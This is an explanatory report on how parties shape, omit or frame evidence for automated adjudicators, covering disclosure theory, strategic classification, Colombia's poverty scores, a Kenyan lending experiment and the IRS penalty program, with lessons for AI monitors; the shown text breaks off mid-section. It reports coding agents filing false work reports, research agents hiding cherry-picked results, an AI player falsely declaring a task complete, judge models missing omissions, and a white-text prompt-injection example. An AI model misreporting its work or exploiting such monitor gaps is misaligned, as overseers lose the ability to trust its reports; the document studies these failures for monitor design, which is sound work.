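# How parties present evidence to automated judges, and what this implies for AI monitors

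## Who writes the evidence an automated judge reads

Government agencies and companies use software, here called automated adjudicators, to make or recommend decisions on tax penalties, welfare benefits, insurance claims, job applications and deleted social media posts. The party, whoever gains or loses by the decision, usually supplies much of the evidence and can tailor it if they know or guess what the software rewards. Some parties now use software of their own. For example, Semuels (2026), in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials*, suggests that patients use AI to respond to insurers that use AI to deny care.

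People who expect an AI assessment try to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they think AI values analysis most, a belief that could be wrong, according to research by Anne-Kathrin Klesse, Jonas Görgen and Emanuel de Bellis reported by Rotterdam School of Management (2025). For example, a job applicant who tells a recruiter that she trusts her instincts and reads people well might rewrite that description around data and method when she learns that an AI system will assess her application, though she herself hasn't changed. The research included twelve studies and 13,342 participants, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*, and some of the studies used real job applications.

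AI developers face a similar situation. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session in which a user asked an agent to stop a database from failing with missing-table errors. The agent added some code and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again at its own routine only after the user complained. The routine was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment.

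A restart exposed the error in that case, but often nobody restarts anything. Developers hand over a task and come back to a report, as Yang and colleagues point out, and an agent that resumes the work in a fresh session depends on the same account. An AI monitor is a judge model (a language model that gives a verdict or score on a case, an answer or a transcript) used to find failure or misconduct in agents' work. If a monitor had read the report in that case and accepted it, it would have given a false pass, which is a verdict that accepts a claim or a run that should have failed.

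Monitors usually read a transcript, which contains the agent's written reasoning, its actions, the tools' replies and the final report. The tools' replies come closest to an independent record, meaning evidence about the case that the party did not write and cannot alter. But the agent chooses which commands to run, so the transcript lacks results from any test the agent didn't run.

### Selective disclosure, framing, fabrication and prompt injection

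Parties can shape a record in ways that have quite different effects on its truth.

Selective disclosure means submitting true evidence that helps and leaving out true evidence that hurts. It misleads only a reader who assumes the record is complete. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, cites a case from the InnovationEval benchmark. Agents ran many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they knew about it. Once the researcher removed the selection that the task's rules did not allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

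Framing means choosing the words, order or category used to present facts. The record stays true and may be complete. Someone who missed a deadline while in hospital can accurately file the request under "illness" or "late paperwork". Order can matter too. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) split transcripts of historical trials at London's Old Bailey into separate items of evidence and showed them to language models playing the court. One version presented the items most favourable to conviction first and the other presented them last, but after three rounds both courts had seen the same evidence. The order still had some effect on the models, so an advocate could gain from order alone, though probably not much.

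Fabrication means submitting false evidence. As used here, the term doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it covers the agent in the database session, which may well have believed its own report. The same gap in an agent's work can lead to either fabrication or selective disclosure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on reviews that required reading a set of files, and many left a required file unopened. An agent that then claimed a complete review had fabricated evidence, while one that didn't mention the unopened file had disclosed selectively, though either could leave a reader equally misinformed. Claims that go further than the records support are harder to classify because they might still be true, so Yang and colleagues separate them from claims that the records contradict.

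Prompt injection means placing text in a document to instruct a model that reads it. For example, an applicant might write "approve this application" in white type on a white page. This instruction makes no claim about the case, so it adds no evidence. If it works, the model approves the application regardless of the evidence.

These differences determine which checks work. Comparing each statement with an independent record can catch fabrication but not selective disclosure, because every statement in a selectively disclosed file is correct. To measure the effect of framing, a tester has to hold the facts fixed and change the author or the wording. This measures persuadability, which is how far a judge's verdict depends on who argued the case.

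### When hiding bad evidence fails

Selective disclosure looks like a safe way to mislead. Two papers from 1981 showed that under certain conditions it achieves nothing.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who cannot lie about a product but may keep quiet. Suppose a closed box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. If the seller says there are at least six, rational buyers infer that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they infer that the box is empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one but not misreport it. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and suggested also applying it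 to regulatory decisions and courtroom battles.

For example, suppose a claim's true value is 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely. Each party knows the value of its own claim and holds a document that proves it. The judge awards the proven value to any party who shows its document, and awards every other party the average true value of the silent parties' claims.

| Parties who stay silent | Award for silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
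|---|---|---|
| 0s, 50s and 100s | 50 | the 100s |
| 0s and 50s | 25 | the 50s |
| 0s only | 0 | nobody |

If everyone keeps quiet, the judge awards 50, and the 100s do better by showing their documents. Once they have left the silent group its average drops to 25, so the 50s want to show theirs as well. Only the 0s remain, and the judge can now read silence as zero. Economists call this unravelling. No rule compels anyone to disclose, and yet the judge ends up knowing the value of every claim. (The steps are steps of reasoning. A judge and parties who have thought it through go straight to the last row.)

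The result holds only if the judge can verify the evidence, knows that it exists, and is sceptical when a party stays silent. Each of these conditions can fail.

Grossman's examples of verifiable statements are a diamond's weight and the number of oranges in a box. No one can verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. If the documents in the example were also unverifiable, every party would claim 100, and the judge would learn nothing from the claims and give everyone 50.

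The assumption that the judge knows the evidence exists is stronger than it sounds. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Suppose instead that half the parties at each value have no document, through no fault of their own, and that the judge cannot tell who they are. Parties with claims worth 100 or 50 still show their documents if they have them. The silent group now consists of the parties without documents, whose claims average 50, and the parties hiding documents that show their claims are worth 0. Parties without documents outnumber the hiders three to one, so the average claim in the silent group is worth 37.5. Every silent party therefore receives 37.5, including the hiders and the honest parties who have claims worth 100 but no documents.

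Scepticism is the condition that people have tested most directly. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), volunteers played a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses, and senders, on average, predicted this accurately. In the three-value example, a judge who keeps treating silence as worth 50 gives 50 to every party worth 0 that stays silent.

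We don't know whether judge models would do better than those volunteers, but the nearest evidence is discouraging. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models were poor at spotting what had been removed from a document. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on medical notes. It paired accurate notes of consultations with flawed copies, some with a fact removed and others with something added or altered. A judge model given the consultation transcript should score the flawed copy lower. Across eight judge designs, this happened 79 to 94% of the time for added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of the time for omissions, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not make the judges usable. In another study, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as plain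 errors, so the weakness may be peculiar to machine judges.

Nobody in these tests was choosing what to leave out in order to win something. A judge also has to notice a gap before it can be sceptical about it, but it could notice that a document is missing and still draw no conclusion. The argument for unravelling depends on that scepticism, so it doesn't apply to a judge that misses the gap.

The remedy that did help Fox and colleagues was to have the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. In the terms of the 1981 papers, this gives the judge knowledge of what evidence should exist. Even the method that caught the most notes with omissions found only 36.9% of them, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of the sound notes.

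Disclosure can also take money or effort. If obtaining the document costs 30, the 100s still disclose and keep 70. The 50s would keep only 20, less than the 25 they get by staying silent with the 0s, so they don't disclose and the judge undervalues them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models such obstacles as a random cost that only the party observes, and works out the exact conditions under which unravelling survives. A surprising consequence is that parties may systematically disclose bad news when costs are uncertain.

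Milgrom's paper describes another limit, which matters for long files. If the judge can take in only some of a party's items, the party reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical judge therefore assumes that each unreported item is no better than the weakest reported one. Parties routinely disclose selectively even though the judge expects it, and the judge never learns the detail in the unreported items.

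### What a published pass mark does

Grossman and Milgrom hold the facts fixed and ask which of them a party will show. In strategic classification, a different body of theory, the party can change the features on which the decision is based. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, the use of methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage.

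Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change features from x to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the change with the largest benefit after costs. Jury wants its decisions to match the truth about the original features, so it has to anticipate Contestant's response when choosing the rule. A person the rule would reject finds the lowest-cost change that leads to acceptance and makes it if the cost is less than the gain, but makes no change if the two are equal.

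Suppose an agency scores applications, and people whose true score is 60 or more deserve the benefit. The agency sets the pass mark at 60. Passing is worth 20 to an applicant, and each extra point takes effort worth 2, perhaps in time spent on the form. An applicant therefore gains by adding up to ten points to reach the mark, so everyone whose true score is between 50 and 60 will do so and be a false pass. An applicant at exactly 50 would only break even, and in the model that applicant does not apply.

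The agency can respond by raising the mark to 70. Climbing ten points uses up the whole value of the benefit, so applicants below 60 give up. The verdicts are right again, except that an applicant at exactly 60 would only break even and doesn't apply. But an honest applicant at 62, who deserves the benefit and used to get it without spending anything, must now spend 16 to win 20. An applicant at 75 still spends nothing, so the burden falls on people who only just qualify. If the applicant at 62 doesn't know how to climb, or thinks it dishonest, the agency turns away someone it ought to pay.

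The repair also assumes that raising a score by one point takes every applicant the same effort. Suppose one applicant hires a consultant who cuts the effort to 1 unit a point. That applicant will raise their score by as much as twenty points, and can clear the mark of 70 from a true score of 51. Another applicant writes with difficulty and needs 4 units a point, so gaining more than five points isn't worth the effort, and a true score of 62 ends in rejection. No single pass mark gives the right result for both. If drafting software cuts the effort to half a unit a point for everybody, applicants can gain forty points and the mark has to go up to 100. As the effort approaches zero, the score stops carrying any information about what each applicant deserves.

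Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for learning a rule that is close to the best possible when the cost function has a fairly simple structure, which they call separable. For general cost functions, they prove that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. They also tested the method on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier once there was a small amount of gaming, even when they had misestimated the spammers' costs.

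Agencies often prefer to keep their decision rules secret. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is unreliable, because rules leak and outsiders can infer much of a rule from who gets accepted. People adapt once they know a formula, as they did with poverty scores in Colombia and in a field experiment in Kenya.

### Adaptation that gives the judge better evidence

Adaptation is often less harmful to the judge than the attic full of books suggests. Later work on strategic classification separates features that cause the outcome from features that only correlate with it. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (Xie, Rauch and Zhang, 2025) uses loans as one example. In its model, an applicant who reduces debt becomes more likely to repay, which is a real improvement. An applicant who opens another credit line may raise the score without becoming more likely to repay, which is gaming.

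Xie and colleagues simulated a thousand applicants in each of five settings and had three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advise them on where to put their effort. Although the models did not know the decision rule, their advice raised both the applicants' scores and their actual qualifications, on average by about as much as the theory predicts for a perfectly calculating applicant. This is mildly encouraging, but no real person took part, and the researchers decided in advance which features counted as causal. In two of the settings, law school and personal income, every feature that applicants could change was causal, so gaming was impossible.

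Many claims concern things that have already happened, so a party can improve only the record, not the facts. For example, someone applying for a mobility benefit might first write that her back hurts. If she learns that the rule depends on how far a person can walk, she can add that she has to stop after fifty metres and attach a letter from her physiotherapist. She has then adapted to the rule, just as the parents with the books did, and the judge has the relevant evidence that her first application lacked.

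*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) gives a reason to think this is common: people without lawyers may leave out important facts altogether because they don't understand which ones matter. A model that reads the incomplete account may not ask for the rest. In one experiment the paper cites, language models filled in assumed values for missing facts without saying so, and went on to an answer, 41.1% of the time. A sceptical judge wouldn't help this claimant either, because it would rule against a silent party on the assumption that the party is hiding something, when the claimant just didn't know the letter was worth sending. A claim worth 100 could end with an award of 0. Publishing the criteria helps both sides in such a case.

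Limited experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can respond to disclosed criteria in the same helpful way. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), an AI player attempted a quest that only one action could complete. The player could also halt and declare the quest complete, but this did not complete it. When the instructions didn't explain what counted as completion, the player ended 18 of 59 games with a false declaration. When one added sentence explained it, the player did so in 0 of 58. It also tried the required action in 42 games with the added sentence, compared with 4 without it. The experiment tested a single system on six versions of one puzzle, so the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight, but the player did use the added information to work on the task.

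People with bad claims can get the same knowledge. Someone who can walk a mile can learn that the rule depends on walking distance and write that she has to stop after fifty metres. Her sentence would match the honest claimant's word for word, so a judge, however skilled, could not tell from reading it which of the two had written it. The judge would need a record that the claimant had no part in producing, such as a physiotherapist's letter that came directly from the clinic.

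## Poverty scores in Colombia and a field experiment in Kenya

Governments that can't observe people's incomes often estimate poverty from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as schooling, flooring and water supply. Economists call this a proxy means test. Colombia introduced one, the Sisbén, in the early 1990s. It turned a household's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. After 2002 the score also determined eligibility for other programmes, including housing improvements and food for the elderly.

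In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010; journal version 2011), Camacho and Conover examined the poverty scores of about 18 million people in urban areas, from interviews held between 1994 and 2003. Their paper reproduces the points table, which can be used to score an invented family of five.

| Component | The family's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education and work | The main earner finished primary school and is self-employed without social security; members over 11 average five years of school | 6.4382 |
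| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, two basic appliances | 17.3502 |
| People and income | Two children and two workers among the five, in two rooms, earning twice the minimum wage in total | 6.0851 |
| Utilities | Mains water, a toilet connected to the sewer, refuse collection | 17.3561 |
| Total | | 47.2296 |

The family misses the cut-off by less than a quarter of a point. Its income per person is 0.40 of the minimum wage, which adds 3.5362 points to its score. An income per person between 0.25 and 0.35 of the minimum wage would add only 2.1828 points, and the family would qualify with a total of 45.8762.

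The family could understate its earnings, the interviewer could write down a lower figure, or a clerk could enter one afterwards. The family could also borrow a neighbour's child for the day of the interview. Six people would then share the same income, giving 0.33 each, and the other answers would stay in the same bands. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding assets and of borrowing and lending children.

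### The jump at the cut-off

The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers. In the early years many people thought that being interviewed was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet.

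Until then there was no clear difference between the number of people scoring just below 47 and the number scoring just above it. A sharp drop at exactly 47 appeared in 1998 and grew in later years.

Economists call a pile-up like this bunching. It is evidence of manipulation because a family at 46.9 lives much like a family at 47.1, so if scores were honest, the number of families at each score should change smoothly across the cut-off. A recession could make many families poorer and shift the whole distribution down, but there is no reason it would cause a sharp break at the cut-off the government chose.

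Camacho and Conover checked several innocent explanations. They worked through the formula's roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump at 47, so the formula does not favour scores below it. To test whether Colombia's 1999 recession was responsible, they applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody gained anything by looking poor. The distribution of scores was smooth around 47 in all three. Municipalities also didn't seem to be getting better at finding poor neighbourhoods, since the mix of richer and poorer areas they visited stayed fairly constant.

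Bunching doesn't show who changed the answers, though. The invented family scores 45.8762 whether it lied, borrowed a child or had a friend at the town hall change its answers, so a chart of scores looks the same in each case. Some manipulation also produces no bunching, because a person who lowers a score may put it well below the line.

The recorded answers offer evidence about who manipulated the scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from those answers, most matched, so people had mostly changed answers rather than typed over the result. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods but were recorded as having the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and they all scored 31. Their records also named the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. It is hard to see how households could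 have arranged that between them.

In all, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% scored below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997.

Camacho and Conover report that the jump was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested, in the six months before an election but not in the other periods they tested. They argue that local politicians lowered scores to win votes, which seems right for much of the manipulation. But they don't rule out that households also misreported on their own initiative, and there is separate evidence that households do this. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an Indonesian study in which a census included a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by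 16%, apparently to look less wealthy.

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million Colombians had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the 415,000 people with near-identical answers are only about a seventh of that three million. They also leave open how much harm the manipulation did. If the people whose scores fell were in real need that the formula had missed, the manipulation may have sent some of the money to people who needed it.

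### Measuring what it costs to change a behaviour

The Colombian records show manipulation only after the fact. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight wanted to measure it in advance and design a rule that accounts for it. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later, retitled version of their paper, describes an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The experiment imitated lending apps common in Kenya, which set credit limits based on how applicants use their phones. Borrowers do game these apps. In one 2015 case, a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

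Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead. Participants installed an app that recorded more than a thousand measures of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Each week they earned a small sum for uploading their data, plus any reward from that week's challenge. Challenges eventually paid up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $10.

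In some weeks nothing depended on how participants used their phones, so the researchers could record their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a random reward for a single behaviour, for example 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250. The researchers took a larger change for a given reward as a sign that the behaviour was easier to change. Texts were very easy to change, calls were harder, and incoming calls were harder than outgoing ones because someone else has to make them. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

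The model behind these estimates assumes that each further change is harder than the last. If a rule pays β per action, a person adds β/c extra actions, the point at which the effort of another would outweigh the reward. Here c is the cost measure for that behaviour. With the estimated costs, a reward of one US cent per action would produce about 29 extra texts a week but only about two extra outgoing calls.

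An ordinary prediction rule finds the weights that best fit natural behaviour. The robust rule finds the weights that will fit best after people have responded to those same weights. For a single behaviour, it chooses α and β to minimise the average over everyone of

(y − α − β(x + β/c))²

Here y is the payment the designer would like to make to a person, x is that person's natural behaviour, and α is a fixed payment. An ordinary rule leaves out β/c. With several behaviours, β and x become lists and c becomes a table of costs.

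As with a pass mark, the problem arises because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If c were the same for everybody, the designer could recover the extra money by lowering α. Suppose the rule pays one cent a call, and one person responds by adding two calls and another by adding four. The second person gets an undeserved two cents more than the first. If the designer halves the rate, the two people add one and two calls, and the undeserved gap shrinks to half a cent, a quarter of what it was, while the reward for real differences in calling only halves. The designer therefore does better by reducing the weight on behaviours that are easy to change, even ones that predict well, though usually not to zero.

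For example, the ordinary rule for guessing income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, took off 0.40 cents for each text sent and added 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call and took off only 0.11 cents for each text sent. It did not count texts received overall, but took off 0.12 cents for each text sent or received in the evening.

### How the two rules performed

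In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted that they had, say, a high income or high intelligence. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. People in the secret condition knew only which characteristic the app was predicting. People in the disclosed condition saw the payment for each behaviour in plain language, and had a calculator with sliders to work out what they would earn.

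The table gives the typical error, in dollars, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics tested. (It is the root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. Replacing a secret ordinary rule with a disclosed robust one raised the error by 9.3%, which Björkegren and colleagues report as the cost of transparency. In the 2020 version of the paper, the figure was about 8%. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce (p = 0.021). For income alone, chance could easily have produced the difference.

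Neither rule was very accurate. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or in intelligence test scores, and a typical error of $4 is larger than the average payment of about $3.50 to $4. The comparison shows how much accuracy each rule lost to manipulation, but a lender would want a better predictor.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they also picked characteristics partly because the two rules came out differently for them. The robust rule's advantage is therefore probably larger here than it would be for randomly chosen characteristics. Some of the robust rules also used slightly wrong estimates of how much people differ in gaming ability, which would have reduced that advantage, although the researchers calculate that the median rule still captured 90% of the possible improvement.

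### What secrecy achieves

The secret rules were the most accurate in the experiment. Even the ordinary rule, when secret, had a smaller error than the disclosed robust rule. When participants had to guess what the app rewarded, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the wrong direction. When they could see the rule, 75% went in the right direction, though few of these changes were individually statistically significant.

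Secrecy can work, at least for a few weeks among people who have no way to find out the rule. The experiment protected secrecy by never giving people a secret challenge for a characteristic after they had seen the disclosed rule for it. Real lenders and welfare offices have less control over what applicants learn, as the man with 30 SIM cards showed.

Colombia also tried keeping the scoring formula secret, starting with a second round of Sisbén interviews in 2003. That round used a new questionnaire and, in some municipalities, limited interviewing before elections. Camacho and Conover regard these changes as improvements, but they also cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documented manipulation by individuals in the new system. Even without knowing the exact weights, households can guess that some answers, such as having a dirt floor instead of a tiled one, will make them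 look poorer.

Companies often combine secrecy with retraining, which means fitting the rule again after behaviour has changed. Retraining can fail to settle on a stable rule. In one simulation, an ordinary rule relied heavily on a behaviour that was easy to fake, so people faked it. The retrained rule gave that behaviour almost no weight, people stopped faking it, and the next rule relied on it again. The rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds. Each version fitted its training data but failed in use, with an average squared error of at least 1,100, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to show how badly retraining can perform. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse, only slightly for income but more for intelligence.

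### What the robust rule needs to know

Robust design requires a group of people whose true incomes or needs are known, a record of how they behave when nothing is at stake, and an estimate of how hard each behaviour is to change. Collecting all this in Nairobi took 19 weeks, including enrolment. The estimates can also go out of date, for instance if the price of a call falls.

The cost estimates may not have to be very precise. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). In a simulation of disclosed rules for income, a rule built on the guesses still cut the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made practically no difference. The cost model predicted that the error of ordinary rules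 would reach $7.78 after disclosure, but it reached $4.64. The model's predictions were much closer for robust rules, so it may be more useful for avoiding fragile rules than for forecasting how badly they will fail.

In the Kenya experiment, people acted alone on their own phones, and accounting for how hard each behaviour is to change helps only because some are much harder to change than others. With the Sisbén, a family would find it expensive to replace brick walls with cardboard, but an official at a keyboard could change the record of the walls as easily as the record of income. If every answer is almost effortless to change, and some families have a helpful official while others don't, the formula above pushes all the weights towards zero and everyone ends up with nearly the same award.

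The alternative is to deter false answers. Camacho and Conover recommend heavier penalties and better detection. They found smaller jumps at the cut-off in municipalities with more community organisations or newspaper readers, where cheating was presumably riskier. But the differences were slight, as a one-standard-deviation increase in either measure was associated with a jump smaller by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

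## Tax penalty requests and third-party records

When people in the United States file or pay their taxes late, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) usually charges a penalty automatically and considers their reasons afterwards. In fiscal year 2023 it assessed almost 46 million civil penalties of all kinds, totalling almost $66 billion, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2024), an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers.

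Taxpayers can ask the IRS to remove some penalties for reasonable cause, meaning they took ordinary care but circumstances prevented them from complying. IRS employees decide many of these requests with a program called the Reasonable Cause Assistant. Like the interviewers who filled in Colombia's poverty questionnaires, the employee turns a person's account into answers that software can process. The wording of a request can affect which answers the employee picks.

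### How the Reasonable Cause Assistant reaches a result

The IRS's *20.1.1 Introduction and Penalty Relief* (2025), a section of the Internal Revenue Manual, gives the rules for using the program. For individuals, the program covers the penalties for filing late and paying late. For businesses, it covers the penalty for failing to deposit payroll taxes on time and in the right way. IRS employees must use it for requests for relief from these penalties wherever it is available.

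The employee first corrects any errors in the account. For example, if the IRS credited a payment to the wrong year, moving it can remove the penalty without an excuse from the taxpayer. The program then checks whether the taxpayer qualifies for First Time Abate, a waiver for people with a clean record over the previous three years. If so, the employee grants the waiver and tells them, whatever explanation they gave, that the IRS removed the penalty because of their record.

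If the taxpayer doesn't qualify, the employee chooses one or more categories that match the explanation. *Interim Guidance on Penalty Relief Advocacy, and Using the Reasonable Cause Assistant* (Olson, 2012), a memo from the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service to its staff, lists some of these categories, including destroyed records, unavoidable absence and an illness that left the taxpayer unable to manage their affairs. The program displays questions about each category, and the employee selects answers and enters dates. Some answers require documents. For others, the employee may accept "credible information" by phone or in writing if it includes specific dates and explains why the taxpayer couldn't comply.

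The program also limits how long a taxpayer may take to file or pay once the obstacle is gone, but the manual doesn't disclose these limits. The program then gives one of five results.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Abate | The taxpayer has shown reasonable cause, so the employee removes the penalty |
| Sustain | The taxpayer has not shown reasonable cause, so the employee refuses the request |
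| Mixed | The taxpayer gets partial relief, for example from one of two penalties |
| Suspend | Information is missing, and the program lists what the taxpayer needs to supply |
| Other | The request is about something else, such as how the IRS calculated the penalty |

Employees remain responsible for the final decision, but the IRS expects them to follow the result in most cases. Before overriding it, an employee must check that they chose every relevant category and the best answer to every question. They must then explain in writing why the result is wrong and cite the part of the manual that supports the override. The IRS recommends a manager's approval but doesn't require it. An override can't conflict with the law or IRS policy.

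The taxpayer's letter never goes into the program, which analyzes the facts an employee enters. According to the manual, this is an "unbiased analysis of the facts of the case". That may be true of the entered facts, but if the employee misreads the letter, the program will apply the rules consistently to the wrong facts.

### The same facts in two letters

Suppose a freelance designer owes $4,000 in tax, due with her return on 15 April. She is in hospital from 2 April to 20 May. Her accountant can't prepare the return without her papers, and nobody else can get them. The accountant files the return on 2 June, and she pays in full the same day. According to the blog post *First Time Abatement for FTF and FTP Penalties* (2012), the usual late-filing penalty is 5% of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, so her penalty is $400. She can't get the first-time waiver because the IRS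 charged her a penalty two years ago.

She might write:

"My accountant files my return every year. This year he filed it late, on 2 June, because he was waiting for papers that only I could get, and I was in hospital from 2 April to 20 May. I paid in full on 2 June. I attach a letter from the hospital."

Or she might write:

"I was in hospital from 2 April to 20 May, as the attached hospital letter shows. Nobody else could get the papers my accountant needed. He filed my return on 2 June, and I paid in full the same day."

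Both letters are true and contain the same facts. But an employee who reads the first one quickly might decide that the taxpayer is blaming her accountant. Under the manual, relying on someone else to file is generally not reasonable cause, because taxpayers can't delegate that responsibility. The program would probably return "Sustain", and the taxpayer would have to pay the $400.

The second letter points to unavoidable absence or illness. The employee would enter the hospital dates and see that the taxpayer filed 13 days after leaving. The program would probably return "Abate". In a very similar example in Olson's memo, a man filed and paid a few days after leaving the hospital, and the program removed his penalties in full.

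A careful employee should reach the same result from either letter, since the manual requires staff to address every reason a taxpayer gives. The second letter's framing helps the judge, because the designer deserves relief and the wording makes the decisive fact hard to miss. Nobody seems to have measured how often wording alone changes the outcome of these requests.

A small change to the facts makes the second approach misleading. Suppose the accountant had received all the papers in March and forgotten to file. The designer could still write that she was in hospital on 15 April, attach the letter and leave the accountant out. Every statement would be true, but her hospital stay wouldn't be the reason the return was late. The manual tells employees to ask why anyone else authorised to act didn't, but an employee who doesn't know about the accountant may not ask. The hospital's letter is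 an independent record of her stay, but it wouldn't help because it contains nothing about her tax papers.

### What advisers learned about the program

Tax advisers slightly overstate the IRS's rule when they warn clients that citing reliance on a tax professional brings an automatic denial of relief for late filing. The IRS manual allows staff to consider other circumstances, such as a taxpayer's lack of access to their own records. In very limited cases, wrong advice on a technical question can also justify relief. For example, an employer might give an adviser full details of its workers' duties, hear that they are contractors, and later learn that the IRS considers them employees.

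The warning is still useful, because it's hard for a sympathetic employee to use an override to help someone who has only blamed their accountant. The manual's example of a reason that might look prudent but can't justify an override is delegating a duty that can't be delegated.

Staff at the Taxpayer Advocate Service had a better way to learn what worked, because they could run the program themselves. They generally had no power to remove penalties, but Olson told them to use the program to find out which categories, if any, would lead to relief. They then exited without changing the account and sent the IRS a recommendation naming the category and explaining how the documents supported it.

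The advocates tested the judge privately before presenting the case, which could look like gaming, but Olson also told them to review the facts independently, and the examples in her memo show them doing so. In one, a man explains that he works a lot, didn't have time to file or ask for an extension, and couldn't pay on time. The advocate goes through the categories and finds none that fits. Olson recommends telling him that the IRS will probably refuse, and forwarding the request without arguing for it. An adviser who cared less about accuracy could use the same knowledge to coach clients. A later section describes templated evidence in disability claims by US veterans.

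Some requests qualify for more than one type of relief, and the choice can affect how much the taxpayer owes. Olson gives the example of a taxpayer with a clean record who was ill for two weeks but didn't pay for a year. The first-time waiver is better here because it removes the whole penalty, while illness would excuse only a short part of the delay. In another example, a fire destroys a taxpayer's records two weeks before the deadline, and the taxpayer files two months later. Either type of relief would remove the whole penalty, but the advocate recommends reasonable cause because it saves the waiver for a later year.

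*Using the First-Time Penalty Abatement Waiver* (2013), Jim Buttonow's article for tax professionals in The Tax Adviser, gives similar advice. It recommends arguing reasonable cause first when a client has a clear case. If the program wrongly rejects a client who qualifies for the waiver, the practitioner should ask the employee to override it, then ask for a manager. If the employee seems unsure how to use the program, the practitioner can hang up and try someone else.

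Calling again is a sensible response to a wrong refusal, but it also suggests that the answer depended on who picked up the phone. The program was supposed to remove that inconsistency. People who know the rules well enough to spot a mistake are more likely to get it corrected.

In the public version of its manual, the IRS blacks out the dollar limits on penalties for which employees may accept an oral or unsigned request. Buttonow filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the limit that then applied to the waiver, and the IRS refused to disclose it. Buttonow still told readers, from experience, that the IRS routinely waived amounts below $1,000 without a written request.

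### The 2012 audit and the 89% error figure

In fiscal year 2009, the first-time waiver accounted for 82% of the penalties that the IRS removed through the program, according to Olson. Those taxpayers got relief because of their records rather than their explanations. Most still had to ask for it, and many didn't know that they could.

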